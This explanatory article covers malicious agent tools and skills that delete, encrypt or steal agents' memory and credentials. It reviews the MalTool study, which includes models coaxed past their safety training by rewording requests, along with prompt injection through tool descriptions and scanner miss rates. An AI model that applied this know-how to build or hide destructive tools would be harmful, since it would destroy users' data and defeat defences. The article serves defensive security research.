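# Deletion and encryption of AI agents' memory, knowledge bases and credentials by malicious tools

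## What an agent stores and how a tool can reach it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions, such as reading files, querying databases or sending messages. It acts by calling tools, which are programs, many of them written by third parties. Between tasks, the agent keeps notes about its user, documents it searches for facts, and the passwords and keys for the services it logs in to. On a personal installation, most of this data sits in ordinary files and databases on one computer, where many of the tools also run.

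A malicious tool is one whose own code harms the user when the agent calls it. It can steal the agent's data, delete it, or encrypt it, which means scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Criminals have long used programs called ransomware to encrypt other people's files and demand money for the key, and they often need a flaw in the victim's system to get the program running. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of malicious tools, points out that these tools need no such flaw. The user installs the tool, and the agent runs it during ordinary work.

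### Where agents keep their data

Hu and colleagues name three stores that last from one task to the next. Agent memory holds records such as user preferences and summaries of earlier work. The knowledge base holds the documents that the agent searches, usually with a vector index (a file or database of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage). The credential store holds passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings that identify a customer to an online service). Developers commonly leave these credentials in a plain settings file called .env. The language model also persists, but losing it would matter little because the owner either uses it over the internet or can download it again.

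OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and message through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, keeps its memory in text files: one for long-term facts, another for each day's notes, and an optional one for the user's preferences. The model remembers only what those files hold, and OpenClaw states that "there is no hidden state". According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the memory files are stored in a workspace folder, and settings, logins and session records in a separate state directory.

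OpenClaw searches its notes using SQLite, a database that fits in a single file, and can match by meaning as well as by keyword. The owner can switch to LanceDB, a vector database, or add a wiki that organises what the agent has learned into something closer to a knowledge base. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the state of the memory index, the logins for model providers and the transcripts of past sessions among the contents of each agent's SQLite file. A tool that destroys this file therefore damages the agent's memory and credentials and erases its conversation history.

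Other OpenClaw credentials are more scattered. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, WhatsApp logins are in their own file, tokens for some connected services are in a second SQLite database, and API keys are in the main settings file, a .env file or the running program's environment.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, follows a similar pattern with fewer databases. It writes notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, to a folder for each project, as an index file and one text file per topic. At the start of every session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first, and it opens the topic files when it needs them. Claude Code keeps these notes on one machine and does not share them with the user's other computers or with cloud sessions, so the owner has no second copy unless they have made one. Its closest equivalent to a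 knowledge base is the project folder, including the instruction files that people write there for the agent. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, also keeps consolidated memory in text files in the user's home folder, where OpenClaw looks for them when a user imports them.

Anthropic's *Authentication* says that Claude Code stores its logins in the Keychain, the system's encrypted password store, on macOS, and in a credentials file in the user's own folders on Linux and Windows. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that the Linux file also held access tokens for several remote services after a developer connected to them.

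Some of these stores are easier to replace than others. A service can issue a new API key. Software can rebuild a vector index from the documents if they survive, though this takes some computing time. An owner cannot replace six months of notes on how a particular person likes to work.

Memory can also restrain an agent. OpenClaw advises users to record approval requirements, temporary constraints and instructions to avoid a tempting action, but warns that memory does not enforce them. If a tool deletes such a note, the agent may do what the note advised against. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, counts permissions, open commitments and credentials alongside memory because any of them can shape or authorise what the agent does next.

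### What happens when an agent calls a local tool

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools under this standard. Despite the name, it is often a small program on the user's own computer. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other two parts: a host, which is the application containing the language model, and a client inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. For a locally installed tool, the sequence runs as follows.

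1. The user copies a short block of settings from the tool's web page into the host's configuration file.
2. At its next launch the host downloads the server, if necessary, and starts it as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program starts. Most hosts then start it again at every launch without asking.
3. The client collects the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. The host passes these to the language model. It does not pass on the code.
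4. The user sets a task. The model picks a tool whose description fits and fills in the inputs.
5. The client sends the request to the subprocess, and the tool's code runs.
6. The tool returns a result, which the model reads before it takes the next step.

Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a local server runs as a subprocess and exchanges requests and replies over its standard streams, the basic text channels between two programs on one machine. The protocol governs only those messages, not what else the code does during step 5. A tool that converts a document and also empties the memory folder can still return a correctly converted document, which is all the model receives. A malicious tool that still performs its advertised function is called a Trojan tool.

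The code can empty the folder because operating systems grant permissions by user account. Each file belongs to an account, and the system checks the account of any program that tries to open, change or remove it. A subprocess normally runs under the same account as the program that started it. The user started the agent and the agent started the tool, so the tool runs as the user. Hu and colleagues describe this as inheriting the agent's privileges, including read and write access to all three stores.

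Strict file permissions do not keep the tool out, because it runs under the owner's account. OpenClaw recommends that only that account have access to the state directory, and Claude Code sets the same restriction on its Linux credentials file. These settings only block other accounts on the machine. OpenClaw correctly advises users to "treat disk access as the trust boundary", which means treating every unrestricted local tool as trusted.

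OpenClaw's plugins are even less separated from the agent, because they run inside its main process instead of in a subprocess. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells owners to treat them as trusted code. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 security advisory confirming that this is the intended design. The workspace folder is the agent's default place to work, but the agent can use full file paths to reach files outside it unless the owner has turned on sandboxing, which confines tools to a restricted environment.

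The Keychain encrypts its contents, but in July 2026 the security firm Silverfort argued that any local process can silently read the login that Claude Code keeps there. This login includes a long-lived token that can be used to get new access until someone revokes it. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope and maintains that the behaviour is not a vulnerability, according to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026). If Silverfort is right, the Keychain does little to stop a tool that the user has installed from stealing the login. If a tool deleted the login instead, the user would have to do little more than log in again.

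A local tool typically cannot see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them in as inputs. This hinders spying more than destruction, because a tool can destroy a folder without knowing anything about the conversation.

Tools usually inherit permissions, but an owner can run one in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own view of the disk. This isolation depends on the launch settings, which the attacker may have written if the tool is malicious. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the supplied settings start the server in a container but attach the computer's entire disk to it with administrator-level access, so a user would be wrong to feel reassured by the container.

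### What changes when the tool is remote

A remote tool runs on someone else's computer and can work only with the requests the client sends it over the web. Its code doesn't run under any account on the user's machine, so it cannot open the user's memory folder. This is a barrier to deleting or encrypting local files, but a weaker one to theft, because the agent may put private material into a request.

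A remote tool can receive access rights as well as text. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how users of an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, gave its tools blanket access, which let the tools read and write across private and public repositories. If an agent's knowledge base is in a hosted database, a remote tool with a write token for that database can do to it what a local tool can do to a folder. Whether a tool can change data depends on where the data is and who has the right to change it. The tool's location alone rules this out only when the data is local and the tool is remote.

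A remote tool can also reach the user's machine indirectly. The model reads the tool's description and replies, and either can carry a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In a demonstration that the NSA recounts, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious server, and the malicious server's descriptions led the agent to expose WhatsApp messages. An attacker could in principle delete files the same way if the agent also has a local tool that deletes them. This would work only if the model followed the injected instructions, whereas code already running under the user's account doesn't depend on the model.

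### Three conditions for an attack

According to Hu and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the user installs the tool, the agent selects it for a task, and its code does harm. An attacker can achieve the first two by writing a name and description that make the tool look useful to the user and then to the model. The attacker can also add a prompt injection to the description so that the model selects the tool over legitimate alternatives. The harm comes from the tool's code, which neither the user nor the model is likely to have read.

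Installation is the easiest of these to underestimate. The MCP server catalogue mcp.so had more than 20,000 entries about a year after it opened, and skillsmp, which lists skills (installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code), had more than 934,000 within months. Zhao and colleagues found that such sites had no robust auditing. A user can also install something harmless that becomes harmful later. Some launch settings fetch the newest version of a server every time the host starts, and the NSA notes that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities without a new request for consent.

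The second condition, that the model selects the tool, does not always have to be met. A local MCP server starts running when the host launches, before the model has chosen anything, and Zhao and colleagues list malicious start-up code as a separate attack. OpenClaw warns that installing or updating one of its plugins also runs executable code. So an attacker who controls a whole server or plugin may only need to put harmful code in it and get it installed. The model must still select the tool when the harmful code is inside a single tool's function, which is the case Hu and colleagues study. A defence that steers the model away from suspicious tools protects only against that case.

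### Deletion, encryption, poisoning and theft

Once its code is running under the user's account, a tool can do four things to a store. They call for different responses and are easiest to tell apart by what the victim has lost and what the attacker could sell back.

| Act | What the victim loses | What the attacker can sell back |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The data, unless another copy exists | Nothing |
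| Encryption | The use of the data while the key is out of reach | The key |
| Poisoning (adding false records) | Grounds for trusting the records | Nothing; the gain comes from what the agent does next |
| Theft | Secrecy; the data itself stays in place | Only a promise not to use or publish it |

Hu and colleagues' taxonomy sorts harms by confidentiality, integrity and availability, as security engineers often do. It puts deletion under integrity and encryption under availability. The two feel identical at first to someone whose agent has lost its memory, but they differ in whether anyone can undo the damage.

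The victim of poisoning may notice nothing, whereas deletion leaves a visibly empty memory folder. Ding and colleagues describe how a false record written during one ordinary interaction can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Theft can be just as hard to notice. For credentials, it is generally worse than deletion, because a thief can use a key that still works, while the owner of a deleted key can ask the service for a new one.

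Ransomware usually relies on hybrid encryption, which combines a symmetric cipher with a public-key cipher. A symmetric cipher encrypts and decrypts with the same key and is fast enough for large files. A public-key cipher is slow and suits short messages, but it lets anyone encrypt with the public key while only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The malicious program generates a random symmetric key k and encrypts each file m as c = E(k, m). It then encrypts k with the attacker's public key, giving w = P(k), and erases k. The attacker can use the private key to recover k from w, and then use k to decrypt the files. An investigator who takes the program apart finds only the public key, which cannot decrypt anything. The attacker does not have to copy any files off the victim's disk, since w can stay there beside the encrypted files until the victim pays.

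The attacker has only that route back to k to sell. If the program erases k and never saves w, or saves w under a public key whose private half nobody kept, the file is as lost as if the program had deleted it, because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The file may even be harder to recover than a deleted one. Ordinary deletion often leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them, and recovery software can sometimes retrieve them, whereas a program that writes ciphertext over the original leaves nothing to retrieve. The victim cannot tell from the ciphertext or the ransom note whether a key survives, so negotiators ask for the decryption of a sample file before the victim pays.

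A harder case to classify is a tool that copies the memory file to the attacker's server, deletes the original and offers the copy for sale. It encrypts nothing, and in Hu and colleagues' terms it is two behaviours, sending a file to a remote machine and deleting a local one. But unlike deletion alone, it lets the attacker sell the data back to the victim, much as a ransomware attacker sells the decryption key.

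Taking data and selling it back differs from encrypting it in ways that affect what the owner should do. The attacker needs an outward connection and enough time to move the data, which is easy for a few text files but harder for a large knowledge base. An encryption attack can leave the data where it is. Payment also buys less when the data has been taken, because the owner may get the file back but can't check that the attacker destroyed the other copy. An attacker who has had an agent's memory in plain text could also add a few false records before returning it, and the owner would need an older copy or a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) to notice.

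If the owner already has a good copy elsewhere, the deletion does little harm and there is no reason to pay for the file's return, but restoring the file does not undo the theft. If the tool had taken the credentials file instead, the owner's best response would be to revoke every key in it, which would make the attacker's copy useless.

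## The MalTool experiment: building destructive tools and testing scanners on them

Hu and colleagues' study, first published in February 2026, examines the code of malicious tools, whereas earlier research mostly examined their names and descriptions. The researchers built MalTool, a system that uses a language model to write malicious tools, then ran six scanners on these tools to see how many a scan before installation would catch. A tool that empties a memory folder needs to run only once, so scanning before installation is among the few defences that could stop it before any data is lost.

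### Thirteen behaviours

The study covers 13 behaviours. Five break confidentiality by sending the tool's inputs to a remote machine, copying them into a local file, sending a local file to a remote machine, reading the user's credentials or using those credentials. Four damage integrity by adding false database records, deleting a local file, deleting database records or downloading a program from the attacker. The other four reduce availability by tying up the processor, tying up the graphics card, delaying the tool's reply or encrypting files.

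Only three of the 13 take existing data away from the agent. Local file deletion removes a whole file of memory, documents or credentials. Database record deletion removes individual entries but leaves the database working, so an agent could keep searching its memory with no sign that part of it is missing. If the entries are credentials, the agent also loses access to the services that require them. File encryption uses hybrid encryption to overwrite a file with ciphertext.

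### How a coding model wrote the tools

MalTool alternates between a coding model and an automatic checker. The researchers describe the effect they want, and the model writes a function. The checker runs the function in a test environment containing fake files, databases and credentials to test whether it has that effect. If it doesn't, the model writes another function.

The checker also rejects functions that work but resemble earlier ones too closely. It breaks each program into structural fragments, such as a loop with its contents, and ignores variable names and literal values. If fragment s occurs A_s times in one program and B_s times in another, their similarity is

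J(A, B) = Σ min(A_s, B_s) / Σ max(A_s, B_s)

where both sums run over all fragments. Two programs with identical structure score 1, and two with no fragment in common score 0. MalTool rejects anything above 0.7. Without some rule of this kind, a hundred tools might be a hundred copies of one program, and running a scanner on them would amount to testing it once. The rule produced more variety for deletion than for encryption. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight means that anyone can download it), the average similarity between accepted tools was 0.09 for file deletion, 0.22 for database record deletion and 0.34 for encryption. The encryption results therefore rest on a narrower sample.

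Hu and colleagues first used versions of GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-Coder-30B whose safety training other people had weakened or removed. Without the checker, 93% to 96% of the file deletion tools worked, as did 96% to 100% of the database ones. Encryption tools worked less often, at 75% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 58% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Phi-4. With the checker, the success rate was 100% for every behaviour and every model. This is partly because the checker admits only tools that have already worked once, but it also shows that the accepted tools were reliable. Each had to pass ten test cases, which for the destructive behaviours meant different file paths, database contents or texts to encrypt.

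Safety training did little to prevent this. When the request was reworded slightly, the original versions of the same three models also produced working tools for all 13 behaviours, as did GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the seven models averaged between 1.0 and 1.6 attempts to produce a working file-deletion tool. For encryption tools, the averages were 1.4 to 2.3 attempts for the four commercial models and 5 to 11 for the three open-weight ones.

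The average cost of a working tool across behaviours was about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o, 1.7 cents with GPT-5.2 and 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. At the Opus 4.6 price, 1,300 tools would cost about $43. Encrypting tools presumably cost somewhat more than average because they took more attempts.

How much this helps an attacker depends on what the tool is meant to do. Any programmer can write a function that deletes a file in a few lines, and a model is unlikely to refuse to write one, so the model mainly helps by producing many different versions. Writing encryption that the attacker can later reverse takes more skill, so an attacker without that skill gains more from a model that can keep trying until a checker accepts the result.

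### What the tools destroyed

The file deletion tools removed a made-up log file, and the checker confirmed that it was gone. The database tools deleted rows from a made-up SQLite table of users with columns for id, name and age. OpenClaw also uses SQLite. A database tool passed if the table lost at least one row. The encryption tools overwrote a made-up text file. To pass, a tool had to replace the file with ciphertext that the checker could decrypt to the exact original with the private key.

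No working agent lost its memory, knowledge base or credentials in these tests, and nobody tried to restore anything from a backup or a damaged disk. The decryption step confirms that the attacker could sell victims a way to decrypt their data, but it doesn't show what a victim could recover without the key.

Adapting the attack from the made-up files to real ones would take little technical work, because agents often keep their memory in the same kinds of file and a local tool can normally change them. The destructive code uses file locations fixed in advance, so the attacker must know where the files are, but this is easy if an agent stores its memory in a default folder. Much less is known about how an agent would respond. It might report a missing memory file, create an empty one in its place, or carry on without a constraint that the file contained. MalTool did not test any of these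 responses.

The rule for accepting encryption tools also excludes any tool that scrambles the file and loses the key, so every encryption tool in the dataset leaves the attacker a working way to recover the data. The experiment therefore cannot show how often ransomware written by a model would permanently destroy a file. The high failure rates without the checker suggest that the question matters, although some of those failures may have been programs that did nothing.

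### Putting the code into working tools

The first dataset contains 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each harmful behaviour, with no other function. Real attackers would more likely use Trojan tools, which also do what they advertise. To build these, Hu and colleagues collected 10,573 tools with English descriptions and public Python source code from three public catalogues. They randomly picked 5,727 to host the malicious code and kept the other 4,846 as harmless tools for measuring false alarms. The harmless tools came from 1,147 code repositories.

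Each host received one harmful function, placed so that it would run whenever an agent called the tool. This gave 441 Trojans for each kind of deletion and 440 for encryption. The researchers had 100 functions per behaviour, so they used each one in four or five hosts.

The researchers then ran 130 of the Trojans by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harmful act. With no failures in 130 trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 2.3% (the 95% confidence limit). The evidence for any single behaviour is weaker. If the researchers spread the sample evenly, they ran ten Trojans of each kind, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

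### What the scanners missed

Hu and colleagues tested six scanners, three of them general-purpose. VirusTotal runs a file through many antivirus programs, and the researchers counted a tool as detected if at least one program flagged it. Bandit checks Python code for insecure practices. Semgrep searches code for patterns, and the researchers ran it with the security company Apiiro's rules for detecting malicious code. The other three, Tencent A.I.G, Cisco MCP Scanner and AntGroup MCPScan, are made for vetting agents' tools and use language models to examine code and descriptions. The researchers also reported results for a combined scanner, which flags a tool if any of the six does.

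The false negative rate is the share of malicious tools that a scanner fails to flag. The rates for the standalone tools were as follows.

| Scanner | Local file deletion | Database record deletion | File encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | Close to 100% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 50% | 69% | At least 76% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 91% | 100% | At least 76% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 92% | 100% | At least 76% |
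| Bandit | At least 39% | At least 12% | At least 76% |
| Semgrep | At least 39% | At least 12% | 99% |
| Combined scanner | 39% | 12% | 76% |

The exact deletion figures for the first four scanners come from an earlier version of the paper, which tested only those four and did not include encryption. The "at least" figures are inferred from the results of the combined scanner, which flags a tool if any of its six members does. It missed 76 of 100 encryption tools, so each member must have missed at least those 76.

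VirusTotal's result is unsurprising, since antivirus programs largely depend on recognising malware that someone has already reported, and these tools were new. Cisco's result is more informative. In the same earlier version, its scanner missed only 5% of the tools that sent their inputs to a remote machine, 7% of those that sent a file there and 1% of those that misused an API key, but it missed 91% of the file deletion tools and all of the database ones. Sending private data to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious in any program, but many legitimate programs delete files to clear temporary data or replace old versions, and the deletion code doesn't show whether the user wanted the file gone.

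In the earlier version, the four scanners together missed 50% of the file deletion tools and 69% of the database ones, the same as Tencent's scanner alone, so the other three added nothing. When Hu and colleagues added Bandit and Semgrep, the combined scanner's misses fell to 39% and 12%. If the original four performed the same in both versions, the two new scanners caught 57 of the 69 database tools that the four had missed. Bandit warns about problems such as carelessly built database queries and weak random numbers, so it may have flagged the way the code was written and not the deletion itself. The improvement therefore probably doesn't mean that the two scanners can recognise an attack on an agent's memory.

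### False alarms on harmless repositories

A scanner can achieve a low false negative rate by flagging nearly everything. The check on this is the false positive rate, here the share of harmless repositories that a scanner flags. Hu and colleagues report it separately for 11 categories of tool, from which an overall rate follows by weighting each category by its size:

overall rate = Σ (repositories in category × rate in category) / 1,147

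For the combined scanner, this comes to 137 of 224 productivity repositories, 160 of 210 for software development, and 87 of 164 for search. Across all categories, the total is 753 of 1,147, or about 66%. The rates for file-system tools (73%) and database tools (76%) are above average, which may be partly because these tools routinely delete files and records. That is unlikely to be the only reason, since development tools also reached 76%.

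The six scanners combined had an accuracy of 81.4%, meaning that 81.4% of their verdicts were right. The test set of 8,174 items contained 7,027 malicious tools (1,300 standalone and 5,727 Trojans) and 1,147 harmless repositories. Because most of the items were malicious, a program that simply flagged everything would have had a higher accuracy, 86%.

The same numbers give a rough count of the malicious tools each scanner flagged. That count is the scanner's correct verdicts (its accuracy times 8,174) minus the harmless repositories it correctly passed. For the combined scanner, that is 6,654 minus 394, or 6,260.

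| Scanner | Reported accuracy | Harmless repositories flagged (calculated) | Malicious tools flagged, all 13 behaviours (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 30.7% | 0% | 19% |
| Bandit | 75.2% | 63% | 81% |
| Semgrep | 42.2% | 17% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41.1% | 38% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 44.7% | 0.6% | 36% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 37.5% | 36% | 33% |
| Combined scanner | 81.4% | 66% | 89% |

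The 30.7% accuracy in the VirusTotal row does not fit the rest of the paper. Hu and colleagues write that VirusTotal missed nearly every tool for every behaviour, which would put its accuracy near 14%. Either one of these claims is wrong or they counted in some other way, so the last column is approximate.

The differences between the scanners are still large enough to be useful. Tencent's scanner flagged malicious tools and harmless repositories at the same rate, so its flags carried almost no information on this test. AntGroup's did slightly worse. Cisco's was by far the most selective, with 7 false alarms in 1,147 repositories, but in the earlier version it mostly caught tools that send data to a remote machine or misuse an API key. It missed 97% of the tools that read the user's credentials from a file. It would protect an owner fairly well against tools that send private data away, but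 hardly at all against tools that delete memory.

### Why the scanners seemed to do better on Trojans

The combined scanner missed only 13.8% of the file deletion Trojans, 13.4% of the database deletion Trojans and 0.5% of the encryption Trojans, although one would expect harmful code to be harder to find inside a working program. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because many of the host tools would have triggered a scanner anyway, and some harmful code may stand out more against the normal code around it.

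The harmless dataset can be used to test how much of the change the hosts alone explain. The researchers randomly split one collection into hosts and harmless tools, so roughly 66% of the hosts should have triggered the combined scanner before anyone altered them. If embedding a function changed nothing else, the scanner would miss a Trojan only when it passed the host, which happens about 34% of the time, and also missed the function. Multiplying these two rates predicts the share of Trojans the scanner would miss.

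| Behaviour | Standalone tools missed | Trojans missed, predicted | Trojans missed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local file deletion | 39% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Database record deletion | 12% | 4.1% | 13.4% |
| File encryption | 76% | 26.1% | 0.5% |

The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the two chances are independent and that a rate measured on repositories also holds for individual tools. For file deletion, its result almost exactly matches the observed figure. False alarms about the hosts would by themselves produce the improvement from 39% to 13.8%, even if the scanner were no better at recognising deletion.

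The other two behaviours depart from the prediction in opposite directions. The scanner missed three times as many database Trojans as expected, so it must have missed some functions inside a larger program that it had flagged on their own. Neither of the reasons that Hu and colleagues give can explain this, because both would lead to fewer misses. The scanner missed fewer encryption Trojans than expected, and almost all of that difference comes from Semgrep.

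### Semgrep's result on encryption

Semgrep missed 99 of the 100 standalone encryption tools but only 0.5% of the encryption Trojans, about 2 out of 440, even though those Trojans contained the same 100 functions. The combined scanner also missed 0.5% of the Trojans, so Semgrep's detections account for practically all of the combined scanner's. The paper does not explain why Semgrep did so much better on the Trojans.

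Something the researchers added when they embedded the functions must have matched a Semgrep rule, unless they ran Semgrep differently on the two datasets. False alarms about the hosts cannot be the cause, because Semgrep flagged only 198 of the 1,147 harmless repositories (17%), and by the method above it would then miss about 82% of the Trojans. Contrast with the surrounding code is also an unlikely explanation, since Semgrep looks for set patterns and doesn't check whether a passage fits the program around it.

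A possible explanation is that Apiiro's rules target patterns common in malware and rare in legitimate code, chiefly obfuscation (deliberately unreadable code, often with encoded text) and code that a program loads and executes while running (Giladi, 2025, *Guard your Codebase*). On a collection of known malicious packages, obfuscation accounted for 66.8% of the unique detections and run-time execution for another 24.5%. Neither pattern has much to do with whether a program encrypts someone's files.

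The attacker's public key might explain the difference. In the standalone tests, the checker passed the key to the function as an input. A Trojan keeps its host's ordinary inputs, so the researchers had to set in advance any other values the harmful code needed. If they wrote the key into the program, it would probably appear as a long block of encoded text, and a rule that detects encoded text could match it in nearly every Trojan.

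This is a guess, but someone with the dataset could test it by looking up which rule matched and running the same rules on benign programs that contain a public key. If the guess is right, Semgrep matched a stored key, and the same rule would flag some benign programs that store one for good reason. Until someone checks, the 0.5% is weak evidence that scanners can catch tools that encrypt an agent's files.

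### A catalogue of 100,000 tools

Malicious tools made up 86% of the items in the test. In a real catalogue they would presumably be a small minority, and this changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of tools that are malicious, t the share of malicious tools that a scanner flags and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged tool is malicious is then

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

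A hypothetical catalogue of 100,000 tools contains 100 Trojans that delete files. The combined scanner catches 86.2% of such Trojans, so it would flag about 86 and miss about 14. If it also flags 65.7% of the 99,900 harmless tools, it would raise about 65,600 false alarms, and only about one in 760 flagged tools would be malicious. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged tool would need almost 700 eight-hour days.

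Hu and colleagues counted misses per tool but false alarms per repository, and a repository in their harmless set held 4.2 tools on average. At that average, the catalogue would have about 23,700 repositories. If each malicious tool is in a repository of its own, the scanner flags roughly 15,500 harmless repositories, and one flagged repository in 180 is malicious. That is a better ratio, but a reviewer would still have to work out which tool in a flagged repository was the problem.

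Even a scanner that caught all 100 malicious tools would, with the same false positive rate, still be wrong about 99.8% of the tools it flagged. At the present detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. Among the scanners that also caught a fair number of malicious tools, Cisco's comes closest, at 0.6%. It would raise about 610 false alarms in this catalogue, which a small team could handle, but if it still missed 91% of the file deletion tools, it would find only nine of the 100.

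A flag from the combined scanner would do little to help a catalogue decide which tools to examine more closely. It multiplies the odds that a tool is malicious by t/f, which here is 0.862/0.657, or about 1.3. A tool with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious before the scan has about a 1.3 in 1,000 chance after being flagged.

### Results from other tests

Other researchers have since tested scanners on different material, mostly skills. Skills consist largely of written instructions, so these results do not carry over directly to the destructive code in MalTool, but they show how much a scanner's score depends on its settings and on the test.

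Cisco's products are the clearest example, because they appear in several studies. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that the Cisco Skill Scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills but also 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner running locally flagged only 6.5% of malicious skills and 0.4% of harmless ones. Part of the gap arises because testers in the first study chose how many alerts it took to call a skill malicious, and a low threshold flags more skills, both malicious and harmless.

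*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP Scanner on 1,907 recorded sessions with servers that the researchers could tamper with. The scanner ran in offline mode, which applies fixed rules to the list of tools that a server advertises. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, which is no better than chance. In this mode the scanner never examines the code, so it has no basis for flagging a destructive tool whose description is honest.

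Adding a language model does not reliably improve a scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested Cisco's skill scanner with and without its optional language model. With a small, self-hosted model switched on, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (85% instead of 91%) and flagged more harmless ones (67% instead of 55%). Among the older tools in the same study, the pattern-matching program YARA caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner but flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones. OSS-Detect-Backdoor produced more alerts on average for harmless skills than for malicious ones.

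The mix of attacks affects detection rates as much as the settings do. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes malicious skills found in circulation, most of which belong to a single type of attack. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 samples of that type, but only 6.7% to 16.7% of three other types, which had 15 to 33 samples each. Its detection rate is about 91% when the four types are pooled, but 33% when each type is given equal weight. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using nearly equal numbers of samples for each behaviour, but averages from a balanced test do not predict how well a scanner would detect the mix of attacks used in practice.

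Several studies have compared scanners on whole catalogues. Because nobody knows for certain which entries are malicious, these studies can measure how often scanners agree but not their error rates. They found very little agreement. On OpenClaw's skill catalogue, *After the Party* (2026) found that at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 listings, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 skills from the same catalogue and a partly different set of scanners. It found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and that agreement between any two scanners was close to chance. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another catalogue, Skills.sh, and found that all five flagged 33 of them.

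Some disagreement between scanners is reasonable, because they examine different features and use different criteria for what counts as suspicious. But it makes it harder for a catalogue's operators to decide what to publish. Blocking whatever any scanner flags, which is how MalTool's combined scanner works, would remove 39% of the listings in *After the Party* and 53% of those in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Blocking only what all three flag would remove about 0.7% in either case, and would let through any malicious tool that even one scanner missed.

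### Limitations and the proposed remedy

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their harmless tools may be malicious, since they came from public catalogues. Even if 50 of the 1,147 repositories were malicious and the combined scanner had rightly flagged all of them, its false positive rate would still be 64%. They also note that they used synthetic data and left out some forms of attack, such as those that unfold over several stages. The experiment covered only Python tools, and error rates might differ for tools in other languages. A scan also applies only to the version scanned, so a later update can introduce harmful code.

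Their proposed remedy is to check a tool's code for discrepancies with its description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) presents a program that does this, DCIChecker. It searches a server's source code for the common ways of registering a tool and extracts the description that a language model would receive. It then follows function calls from the tool's entry point to collect the other code that determines what the tool does, and compares that code with the description.

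This would supply some of the context that the scanners in MalTool lacked. A function that deletes files is suspicious in a weather tool but normal in a file manager, and a scanner could use the description to tell the two apart. It should work best on Trojans whose advertised job has nothing to do with stored data. File managers, note-taking tools and database tools are harder, because their descriptions already cover deletion and they also have the best reasons to access an agent's memory. For those tools, whether a deletion is harmful depends on which file a particular call deletes and whether the user asked for it. A scan before installation cannot establish this, but a policy enforced while the tool runs might.

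## Malicious tools and skills found in circulation

Hu and colleagues wrote their destructive tools themselves. Researchers searching public catalogues have found hundreds of malicious skills written by other people. Most of the ones they have classified steal data or install more malware. The confirmed destructive cases, which come from outside these searches, are a security company's demonstration, a tampered programming extension and two worms that spread through software packages.

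### A survey of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two community catalogues in January 2026. They searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers passwords or text that tells the agent to override its user. They found at least one pattern in 4,287 skills. The researchers ran these in isolated containers, with a limit of 60 seconds, and planted fake API keys and SSH keys (which give access to other computers) as bait. They saw something suspicious in 762 cases. Two reviewers then read the code and logs and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The catalogues removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

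Most of the skills combined several techniques, so the groups overlap.

| What the skill did | Skills | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran injected commands or code downloaded from elsewhere | 118 | 75% |
| Manipulated the agent or took excessive permissions | 109 | 69% |
| Collected credentials | 107 | 68% |
| Sent data out | 90 | 57% |
| Hid code or instructions | 25 | 16% |
| Searched the file system | 12 | 8% |

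Liu and colleagues give no count of destructive skills, and their method could not have produced one because none of the 14 patterns covers deletion or encryption. The second row of the table is "impact", a heading they adapted from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Their version of the heading does not cover destroying data or encrypting it for ransom, though the original includes both.

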